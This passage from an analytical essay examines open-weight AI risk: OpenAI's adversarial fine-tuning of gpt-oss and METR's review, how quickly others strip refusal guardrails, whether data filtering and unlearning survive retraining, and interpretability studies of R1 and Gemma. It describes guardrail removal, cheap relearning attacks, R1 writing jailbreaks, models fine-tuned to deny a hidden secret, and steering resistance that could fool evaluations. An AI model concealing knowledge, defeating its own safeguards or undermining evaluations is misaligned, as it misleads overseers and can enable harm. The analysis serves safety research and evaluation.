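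The added training did little to improve the model's hacking. There were no refusals for the training to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The model chose not to browse 74% of the time, and what it found helped it progress in only 4% of cases. The researchers tried several other ways to draw out more ability, but none added more than four percentage points.

The comparison with open models was closer. The modified gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, within the margin of error of all three open models on the long written answers, and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on published procedures. On unpublished procedures, gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin both before and after the added training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to open models' abilities in biology without substantially advancing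 them.

OpenAI had not given the other open models the same extra training, and it gave them no browser for most of the biology tests. That understates the worst case for those models, so the gap between them and gpt-oss is probably smaller than the scores suggest. OpenAI's conclusion also relied on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out after testing had begun. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the modified gpt-oss for OpenAI, could compare it with only one open model, DeepSeek R1-0528, and found gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points better on average.

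The small differences also depend on which version of the model OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version, which scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge. In the model card, which used the release version, o3 comes first. No decision should rest on differences of one or two points on these tests.

### What METR was asked to check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR (2025) published an account of its part in the review on 23 October. Its nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval of the text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

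METR could recommend further tests, or ways to draw out more dangerous ability, only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, which it had put through the same kind of training as a trial run. It also held a one-hour question session. METR therefore judged the plan for the gpt-oss experiments before OpenAI ran them.

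METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing the risk | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI put the total at nine, probably because it counted one recommendation that METR considers only partly met. Some of the changes improved the study a lot. OpenAI had been using a version of the published-procedures test that overstated performance, and it reran every model on a corrected version. It also added training material closer to that test, reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability, and stated its assumptions about the attacker.

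OpenAI declined some of the reviewers' suggestions, including broader use of best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the system keeps the best. It expected little further gain from rerunning all its tests this way. One reviewer thought the published-procedures test was a poor match for real laboratory work, but OpenAI declined to drop it from its criteria because no other test gave the same signal.

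The partly met recommendation was the most important one for the release decision. METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not show METR the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests METR considered, all but the published-procedures test. Without the thresholds, readers can see that gpt-oss was mostly below o3 but can't tell how far o3 was below the High level.

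METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI had asked it to check whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were right. METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or help that others might give attackers by accident. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the improved weights. An attacker who started from those weights would need much less money and skill than the one in OpenAI's study.

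### From scores to a release decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either domain. The company then published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to this decision. The abstract of a later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the ICLR conference in 2026, makes the more modest claim that the results led the researchers to believe the net new harm was limited.

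OpenAI was in effect applying a stricter requirement to open weights. Less than three weeks earlier, it had released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that it treated as High capability in biology, with safeguards. It published gpt-oss only after concluding that the model would stay below High even if someone trained it for harm. This was a harder test of what the model could do, but OpenAI did not have to explain the model's internals.

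This is a good way to set a requirement, because it tests the harm people fear from open weights and a developer can meet it. But it is expensive, and a small laboratory might not have OpenAI's training system or specialist data. A weaker attempt at the attack would make the model look safer than it is.

I would put less trust in the margin than in the method.

METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the modified gpt-oss came close to o3 on several tests. A small margin below the threshold is a bigger problem for published weights than for a hosted model, because any later increase in what people can get out of the weights permanently reduces that margin.

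### Techniques that arrive later

OpenAI estimated what an attacker could do with the money, data and techniques of August 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have more money and better data and techniques. Zhang's taxonomy lists six attributes of an attacker that evaluators should specify in advance, including time horizon. OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, data and money, but not a time horizon.

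New techniques have improved old weights before. In early 2025, researchers in an experiment called s1 fine-tuned an open Qwen model from the previous autumn on 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning, and it became much better at competition mathematics. The examples came from a newer kind of model, so Qwen's developer could hardly have tested this method before release.

The hacking results look most exposed to this problem. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to problems that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. The researchers list their simple scaffolding as a limitation of the study.

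Repeated attempts are another way to get more from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the worked example, their formula is

share solved = 1 − (1 − s)^m, where m = n^a.

Here s is the chance of success on one attempt, n is the number of attempts, and a measures how independent the attempts are. If a is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, the model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, so many attempts count as only a few independent ones. The researchers' fit gave 367 attempts.

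Invented values show how sensitive the number of attempts is to s. With s at 20% and a at 0.31, the model needs about 360 attempts. If a better technique raises s to 30%, it needs about 80, a reduction of more than three-quarters. The researchers add that hundreds of attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer.

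Outsiders soon found that gpt-oss performs better when it can make many attempts at a problem. In October 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* compared four open models on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Each model wrote up to 5,000 candidate solutions per subtask. gpt-oss-120b scored highest by a wide margin and was the only one with the potential to reach a gold medal. The two gpt-oss models also gained more from extra attempts than the others.

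OpenAI had found no benefit from more attempts on its tacit-knowledge test, where it took the most common answer from several tries. The contest result probably differed because a programmer can run each solution and see whether it works, so one good attempt in thousands is enough, while a majority vote misses a correct answer that most attempts don't reach. Hacking is more like programming in this respect. The contest result doesn't show that gpt-oss can hack better than OpenAI measured, but it makes the decision not to rerun every test with best-of-N look less safe.

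Other uses have been clearly benign. OpenAI later used gpt-oss to build gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. Neither this work nor the programming result measured what gpt-oss could do in biology or hacking after August 2025, so they neither confirm nor refute the original estimate.

The worked example shows how much later discoveries could matter. Suppose a perfect test shows that a model is harmless in the first period, and the developer publishes the weights. In each later period there is a chance h that somebody finds a technique that makes the model harmful, and from then on it does damage of 150 per period. The total benefit over ten periods is 100. The expected damage equals that benefit when h is only about 1.5%, or a 13% chance that somebody finds such a technique at some point in the nine later periods. If the provider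 instead hosted the model and withdrew it after one harmful period, the expected net benefit at the same h would still be about 75.

People who develop better techniques can apply them to better models too, which weakens this objection. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. An attacker in 2026 would have little reason to prefer gpt-oss unless its small size mattered, so its marginal risk would be low. The problem of later techniques is therefore most serious for the strongest open model, and becomes less serious as others overtake it.

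However, this reply depends on the newer models already being out, and each of their developers could make the same argument. Wallace and colleagues share Bengio and colleagues' worry that small increases in risk add up, and ask developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

A developer could also repeat the worst-case test after publication. OpenAI cannot recall the gpt-oss weights, but if it retested the model every six months with the newest techniques, it could warn the people who defend against biological and software attacks. It would also learn how quickly such estimates go out of date, and so how large a safety margin to require for its next open model.

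### What knowledge of internals could have added

All of OpenAI's evidence was behavioural. This was enough to find out what the model could do when it didn't refuse, without locating the mechanism of refusal.

Studying the model's internals could have helped more with dormant abilities, which the weights already support but none of the tests brought out. A model that fails to find the error in a laboratory procedure may lack the knowledge, or may have it and fail to use it. Researchers could try to tell these apart with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If the probe could distinguish faulty procedures from sound ones even when the model's answers were wrong, a later technique might well bring out that ability, and OpenAI would have had reason to demand a larger margin.

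Finding nothing with the probe would be only mildly reassuring, because a better probe might succeed. Such evidence can raise an estimate of the worst case more easily than it can lower it. To publish weights with confidence, a developer would want an upper bound on what anyone could get the model to do at a given cost, and current methods cannot supply one.

A bound would also have to cover abilities the model does not have yet. OpenAI's work on training data suggests these are hard to predict. Before training gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved some biology-related data. It then gave o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, equivalent training not to refuse requests, and the two models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that attackers might gain little by adding such data back, but they list the possibility that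 it would help as a limitation of the study.

Even complete reverse engineering of gpt-oss would explain only the model that OpenAI published, while the danger comes from models that other people make by training it further. To put an upper bound on that danger, researchers would need to understand how a network changes as it learns, as well as how the finished network works.

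## Training by others: guardrails removed and knowledge left out

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers retrained the model to see how dangerous outsiders could make it. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that outsiders have made hundreds of versions without guardrails since the release.

### Guardrails removed in minutes

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI security company, published tests of two open models without their guardrails (carried in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The *Financial Times* removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free tool from GitHub and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a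 poison-gas attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

These tests show that the refusals were gone, but not whether the answers were correct or would have helped someone who could already use a search engine. For a model as old as Llama 3.3, the marginal risk may be small.

The speed is more worrying. The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, a newer Google model, within 90 minutes of its release. Anthropic needed more than four and a half hours to switch off Fable 5 after receiving the government's order. If Weidmann's claim is right, an altered Gemma 4 existed sooner than most companies could have withdrawn even a hosted model.

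Weidmann also said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with his tool since he released it in 2025, and had downloaded them 13 million times. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, gives an independent figure from Hugging Face, which listed over 6,000 models altered by the same general method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Weidmann's two numbers work out to about 3,700 downloads per altered model. One person can download a file many times, and automated systems download files too, so this is not a count of users. But it shows that most people who use an altered model don't have to alter anything themselves, because somebody does the work once and puts the result online.

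Nobody knows what most users do with these models, because the models run on the users' own computers. NPR found a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and somebody on a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to a person planning scam calls. The models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worried less about the information altered models provide than about the cheerful encouragement some of them give to people with violent plans.

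Google told the *Financial Times* that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own models before release. Meta declined to comment. Hosting sites could remove the altered models, but Weidmann told NPR that he was preparing to keep his tool available if they did. As with LLaMA, a takedown would mostly stop casual users.

### When understanding makes a model easier to alter

The method behind most of these altered models grew out of a 2024 interpretability finding about how models refuse requests, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). Before that, people could remove guardrails by training a model further, but according to NPR this used to take time and deep expertise.

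Understanding a model can make it easier to alter. Whether that is a problem depends on who has the weights. When Anthropic's researchers found the direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to its awareness of being evaluated, only Anthropic could act on the discovery, which it used to run a better test. If a model's weights are published, anyone who reads about one of its mechanisms can change it for any purpose.

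If a developer must publicly explain a model's internals before publishing the weights, including how its guardrails work, the explanation may show people how to remove them. The developer could instead share the explanation in confidence with an independent examiner. That would protect the details for a while, but once the weights are public, other researchers can make the same discovery.

The 2024 research was still worth doing, because it also showed that refusal was a much weaker safeguard than it looked, and developers need to know that before they rely on refusal rates. But the finding was more useful for removing refusals than for making them last.

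### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's guardrails is enough to make it harmful only if it already has harmful knowledge, and training a model to refuse requests leaves that knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from acquiring such knowledge at all. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, or at the UK AI Security Institute.

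Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (or weights), on 550 billion tokens of text per model. A token is a word or part of one. They left one model's training text unfiltered. For the others, they first removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of specialist terms, which another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then classified the rest by their content. The researchers also tried skipping the classifier and removing every document the list had caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase that used higher-quality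 text, compared with 4.96% in the final phase for the two-stage filter.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and ran for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so they measure dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they made a harder version that hid the options. On the harder version the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

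The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards. Outsiders can usually undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps.

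They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. The filtered models knew no more about the dangerous subject afterwards. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working, so a safeguard of that kind can fail without anyone attacking it.

### What 10,000 steps are worth

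Overcoming this resistance costs little. The added text was about 0.06% of the amount used in the original training, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At $2 an hour for each processor, the rental price assumed earlier for gpt-oss's training, the attack would cost about $70, and at twice that price it would still cost less than $150. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

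O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle may be finding the right text. The question set's creators reported that it and the related data cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless. Truly dangerous text should be harder to get. But O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it. A state weapons programme would presumably have the text already.

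A user can also get around the filter without any training by giving the model the missing text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, because they could still understand text containing facts they lacked.

Models with circuit breaking failed to give the answer even when the abstract contained it, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best results across the attacks. But no defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text.

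How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the text, the user could find it too, so the model adds little. The model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several, which the multiple-choice questions did not test. But a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be bad at searching for it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts search their own field better than novices do. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models.

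In one experiment, the researchers had an AI model rewrite biology papers to contain false information and then trained models on them, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect better than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough vocabulary from them to guess better.

The models were also small; gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original question set, and they did not train any of the models as chatbots.

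### Where filtering does not work

Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It works poorly on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with a harmful request, because a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Filtering cannot replace refusals, and it could not have prevented the cheerful encouragement that worried Hunter.

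Computer security is another hard case, because a developer that removed all knowledge useful for breaking into software would also remove much of what people need to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

Even in biology, filtering gpt-oss's training data seemed to make little difference once OpenAI had retrained the model to be harmful. OpenAI's filter may have been narrower than the blunter filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every document containing two or more terms from its list. But Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

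Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection with the *Financial Times*. A model trained without knowledge of a danger may be "naive" and fail to detect that someone is using it for harm. This would matter more when a company runs a filtered model as a public chatbot than when a criminal runs one at home, since the criminal would disable any warnings anyway.

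### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Filtering has to happen before training, and developers have already trained most of today's models on unfiltered text. The alternative is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge tends to come back.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested methods for making a model forget a subject. Most of them brought the model's accuracy on that subject below 0.40, where random guessing would give 0.35. The researchers then trained the models on text similar to the forgotten material but distinct from it. With most methods, accuracy was above 0.45 after one pass through that text and around 0.50 after five. The researchers' own method kept accuracy below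 0.40 throughout.

In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model forget a set of facts, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them. The model recovered much of the rest. Most of the unlearned models recovered the target knowledge even when retrained on harmless data. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that unlearning methods tend to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. It cites one attack that recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge through prompts alone.

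Other researchers report better results. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that had unlearned certain visual knowledge answered 29.3% of the relevant questions correctly, and 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery than with earlier methods. It compares models that had initially forgotten equally well, which is fairer than comparing recovery from different starting points.

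In these cases the inventors of each method also tested it, and such results have often failed to hold up. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Inventors and attackers also measure different things. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make results comparable by running the same nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

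Filtering generally lasts longer than unlearning, though the size of the advantage varies widely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an ordinary one. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text after filtering of whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after filtering of individual tokens.

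The advantage of filtering grew with model size. But larger models also recovered with a smaller share of their original training computation, whichever method the researchers used. This is a bad sign for the largest open models, although nobody has run the experiment on one.

Combining methods may help. *DETER* (2026) reports that training a small model against medical knowledge from the start, while also filtering documents, balanced resistance and general ability better than the training without filtering. The largest model tested had just over a billion parameters, and the paper cautions that the trend may not extend to larger models or to hazardous knowledge.

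*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies the same question in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. It cites an experiment on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of some viruses out of its training data. Others trained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well it would have done without the filter, so the experiment does not show how much protection the filter gave.

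AE Studio (2026), a company that worked with Anthropic, describes a way to postpone the decision. The developer trains the model to store knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as advanced virology, in separate modules, then removes those modules before publishing the weights. A single training run could then produce both a full model to host for vetted customers and a reduced one to publish. AE Studio says the removal held when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. Its account is a press release, so the claim needs an outside test.

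### Evidence that survives alteration

An understanding requirement for open weights has to account for further training by others. A high refusal rate, or even a full explanation of how a model refuses dangerous requests, applies only to the version the developer publishes.

The requirement should therefore cover every model that others could easily make from the released one. Let B be an attacker's budget of money, data and skill, and let R(B) be the set of all models an attacker could make from the released weights with that budget, including the released model itself. A safety claim counts as evidence for publishing only if it holds for every model in R(B). A claim about refusals fails even when B is tiny, while a claim that the weights lack some piece of knowledge can hold until B is large enough to teach it.

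OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss covered one of the many models that further training could produce, the most dangerous one its researchers could make. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Studying a model's internals could add to these tests if it could show whether the dangerous knowledge is absent from the weights or only suppressed. An attacker has to supply absent knowledge from outside, but can bring suppressed knowledge back with a little training.

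One way to test whether unlearning worked is to compare the model with another of the same size that was never trained on the subject, and measure how much text each needs to learn it. *DETER* reports a ratio of this kind, with a filtered model as the standard. For example, with invented numbers, if the filtered model needs 300 million tokens and the released model needs 3 million, the ratio is 0.01, and the released model almost certainly already had the knowledge. A ratio near 1 would mean that unlearning worked about as well as never teaching the subject.

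This test requires training a comparison model from scratch, which is expensive, and developers are unlikely to do that for their largest models. The attack may also teach the model the facts it is meant to uncover, so correct answers afterward don't prove that the facts were in the model before. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) supports this objection with experiments.

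Retraining on harmless text avoids much of the second problem. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the retraining data does not overlap with the facts the researchers test for. A model that never learned those facts should not produce them after this training, while a model that has unlearned them tends to. If the facts come back, they were probably still in the weights. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that they are gone, because different training might have brought them back.

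Interpretability might eventually answer the question without a second model, by showing what missing knowledge looks like inside a network. O'Brien and colleagues say there has been little research on this, and they published their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could compare them. TecnoAndroid's *AI*, an Italian news report, describes a related plan by Base Labs, Hugging Face and Goodfire, an interpretability company, to publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models. Such a test would be reasonable to require one day, because it would answer a narrow question about one subject and wouldn't need complete reverse engineering.

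Filtering the training data also requires the developer to have the evidence earlier, before training. A developer that discovers dangerous knowledge just before publication can't filter it out without training the model again. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run. For open weights, the decisions that matter most for this kind of safety may come months before anyone considers release.

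Customers can also alter hosted models if the provider offers fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point out that several studies removed safeguards through such a service. But the provider keeps control of the altered models, so for hosted fine-tuning R(B) contains only the altered models that the provider fails to stop.

### What alteration does to the arithmetic

In the worked example, a flawed model with published weights does damage of 150 in each of ten periods, and publishing breaks even at a flaw probability of 6.7%. Suppose that alteration by others doubles the damage to 300. A flawed model is then worth 100 − 3,000, or −2,900, and the expected value of publishing is

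100(1 − *p*) − 2,900*p* = 100 − 3,000*p*.

The tolerable flaw probability falls to 3.3% for a published model. It stays at 41.7% for a hosted model that the provider withdraws after one period, provided that nobody steals the weights or alters the model through a fine-tuning service. At a flaw probability of 5%, publishing now loses 50 on average, so the developer should not publish without better evidence. A perfect test before publishing would be worth 95 instead of 70.

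Safeguards that resist alteration can recover some of this. They may delay the added damage or prevent part of it:

| Effect of alteration by others | Total damage over ten periods if the model is flawed | Tolerable flaw probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 6.7% |
| Adds 150 per period from the start | 3,000 | 3.3% |
| Adds 150 per period from the sixth period on | 2,250 | 4.4% |
| Adds 15 per period, because safeguards prevent nine-tenths of it | 1,650 | 6.1% |

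All four rows assume that alteration only worsens a flaw the published model already has, but it can also make a sound model harmful. Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance that the model is flawed as published and, if it is sound, a 10% chance that others can cheaply turn it into one that does damage of 150 per period. The combined chance of harm is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, and publishing loses 77 on average. A developer that tested only its own version would expect to gain 70.

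If the weights contain dangerous knowledge and only refusals keep users from getting it, the 10% should be close to 100%. The case for publishing then depends on marginal risk.

The last row of the table is also harder to achieve than it looks. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten people who try to alter a model prevents less than nine-tenths of the damage if the tenth puts the altered weights online. The strongest protection that filtering offers may be the work of collecting dangerous text, but once one person has done that work and shared the result, everyone else can download it.

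## Understanding gained from published weights: DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma

Researchers had the weights of filtered and unlearned models, so they could attack the models to find out how well those safeguards held. Critics can use this to object to strict understanding requirements. If a developer must understand a model's internals before publishing its weights, but much of that understanding comes from outsiders who study published weights, the requirement prevents the research needed to meet it.

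Real examples support the objection. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Google's Gemma models are much smaller, but Google has also published tools for studying their internals.

### What outsiders learned from R1

R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In 2025 Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on it, as Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes. Sparse autoencoders are the usual form of dictionary learning. At one point in the network, the model's internal state is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds x from a few of them. A typical one learns by minimising

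‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. To test the guess, they steer the model with the feature's direction and see whether its behaviour changes.

Goodfire found features in R1 for behaviours such as backtracking, in which the model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. Strengthening a division feature could make R1 divide when the question asked it to multiply. This kind of steering worked only if it began after the stock opening of the chain of thought, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects the model treats the opening as part of the prompt.

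R1 also resisted strong steering. When researchers push a feature too far, an ordinary model usually becomes fixated on the topic and then incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when they pushed further. Goodfire guesses that the model detects its own confusion and corrects course. Anthropic used steering to test how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it was less aware of being tested. A model that counteracts steering could make such a test falsely reassuring. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

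Other researchers tested R1's behaviour. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a significant safety gap between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A smaller model did worse on every safety test after it was distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning predecessor. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small Gemma and Llama models. Most of this work needed only the ability to run the model, which a hosted service also provides.

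### What Google's tools for Gemma revealed

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind’s Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. A successor covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Few outside groups could afford to do this.

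Outsiders used the original tools to study hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they then calculated

(share of known items that activate it) − (share of unknown items that activate it),

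and the reverse. Some features in the middle layers separated known from unknown items across all four categories. One was active on LeBron James, for instance, and another on an invented player called Wilson Brown.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown items. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. So the features influence whether the model admits ignorance. They are less useful for predicting mistakes. The best feature for this scored 73 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

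In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools could expose a model that hides something. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One model, for example, gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but would not admit to assuming this. A smaller AI model then had to guess the secret, with or without evidence from the fine-tuned model's internals.

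Evidence from internals helped in most settings, but the best methods did not use it. The researchers wrote the first few words of an answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. In an earlier draft, methods that read internals had looked much better on one kind of model because narrow training had left obvious traces in its activity. The researchers removed this advantage by mixing ten times as much unrelated chat data into the training data.

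### Whether the research needed published weights

These researchers had to read a model's internal state, change it while the model ran, or train the model further. A developer could run such experiments on its own servers without releasing the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open weights "substantially lower".

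Developers rarely give such access. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally see only a model's inputs and outputs before a release. Secure access also lets the developer control who does research and, often, what they can publish. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, it needed OpenAI's approval of its text. Researchers who have downloaded the weights need nobody's approval, and anyone can repeat their work. Secure access therefore replaces the technical benefits of open weights more easily than it replaces researchers' independence, unless someone other than the developer decides who gets access.

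Much of the research would have been possible if developers had published only small models. DeepSeek, for example, could have published the distilled versions of R1 and kept the full model on its servers. Goodfire studied the full R1, but warned that most independent researchers would find it hard to run, and published lists of example texts to help them. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay found little sign that safety researchers had used the full weights of R1 or V3. They mostly used smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Another commenter replied that people do use 70-billion-parameter models and would probably move to larger ones.

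Developers can also do the research themselves. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hosted model, plans rhymes in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", the model activated a "rabbit" feature before writing the next line, and changing that feature changed the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes this as the first causal evidence of planning that a model does not write out. But another developer might not look for such planning, or might not publish an unwelcome result.

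The requirement is therefore circular only if it demands knowledge that nobody can get without publishing that particular model. A developer could instead publish a smaller model, give outsiders secure access to a larger one, and use what they learn when deciding whether to publish the larger one. This depends on findings from one model applying to another.

### Do findings carry over?

Findings about a model often still hold after fine-tuning. Gemma Scope's autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, before Google trained it to chat, yet Ferrando and colleagues used their features to control the chat version's refusals. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of its features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares another Qwen model with the version distilled from R1. The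 researchers traced the distilled model's hesitation words to 2.4% of the features that captured the difference between the two. Removing these features made answers shorter, often with no loss of accuracy.

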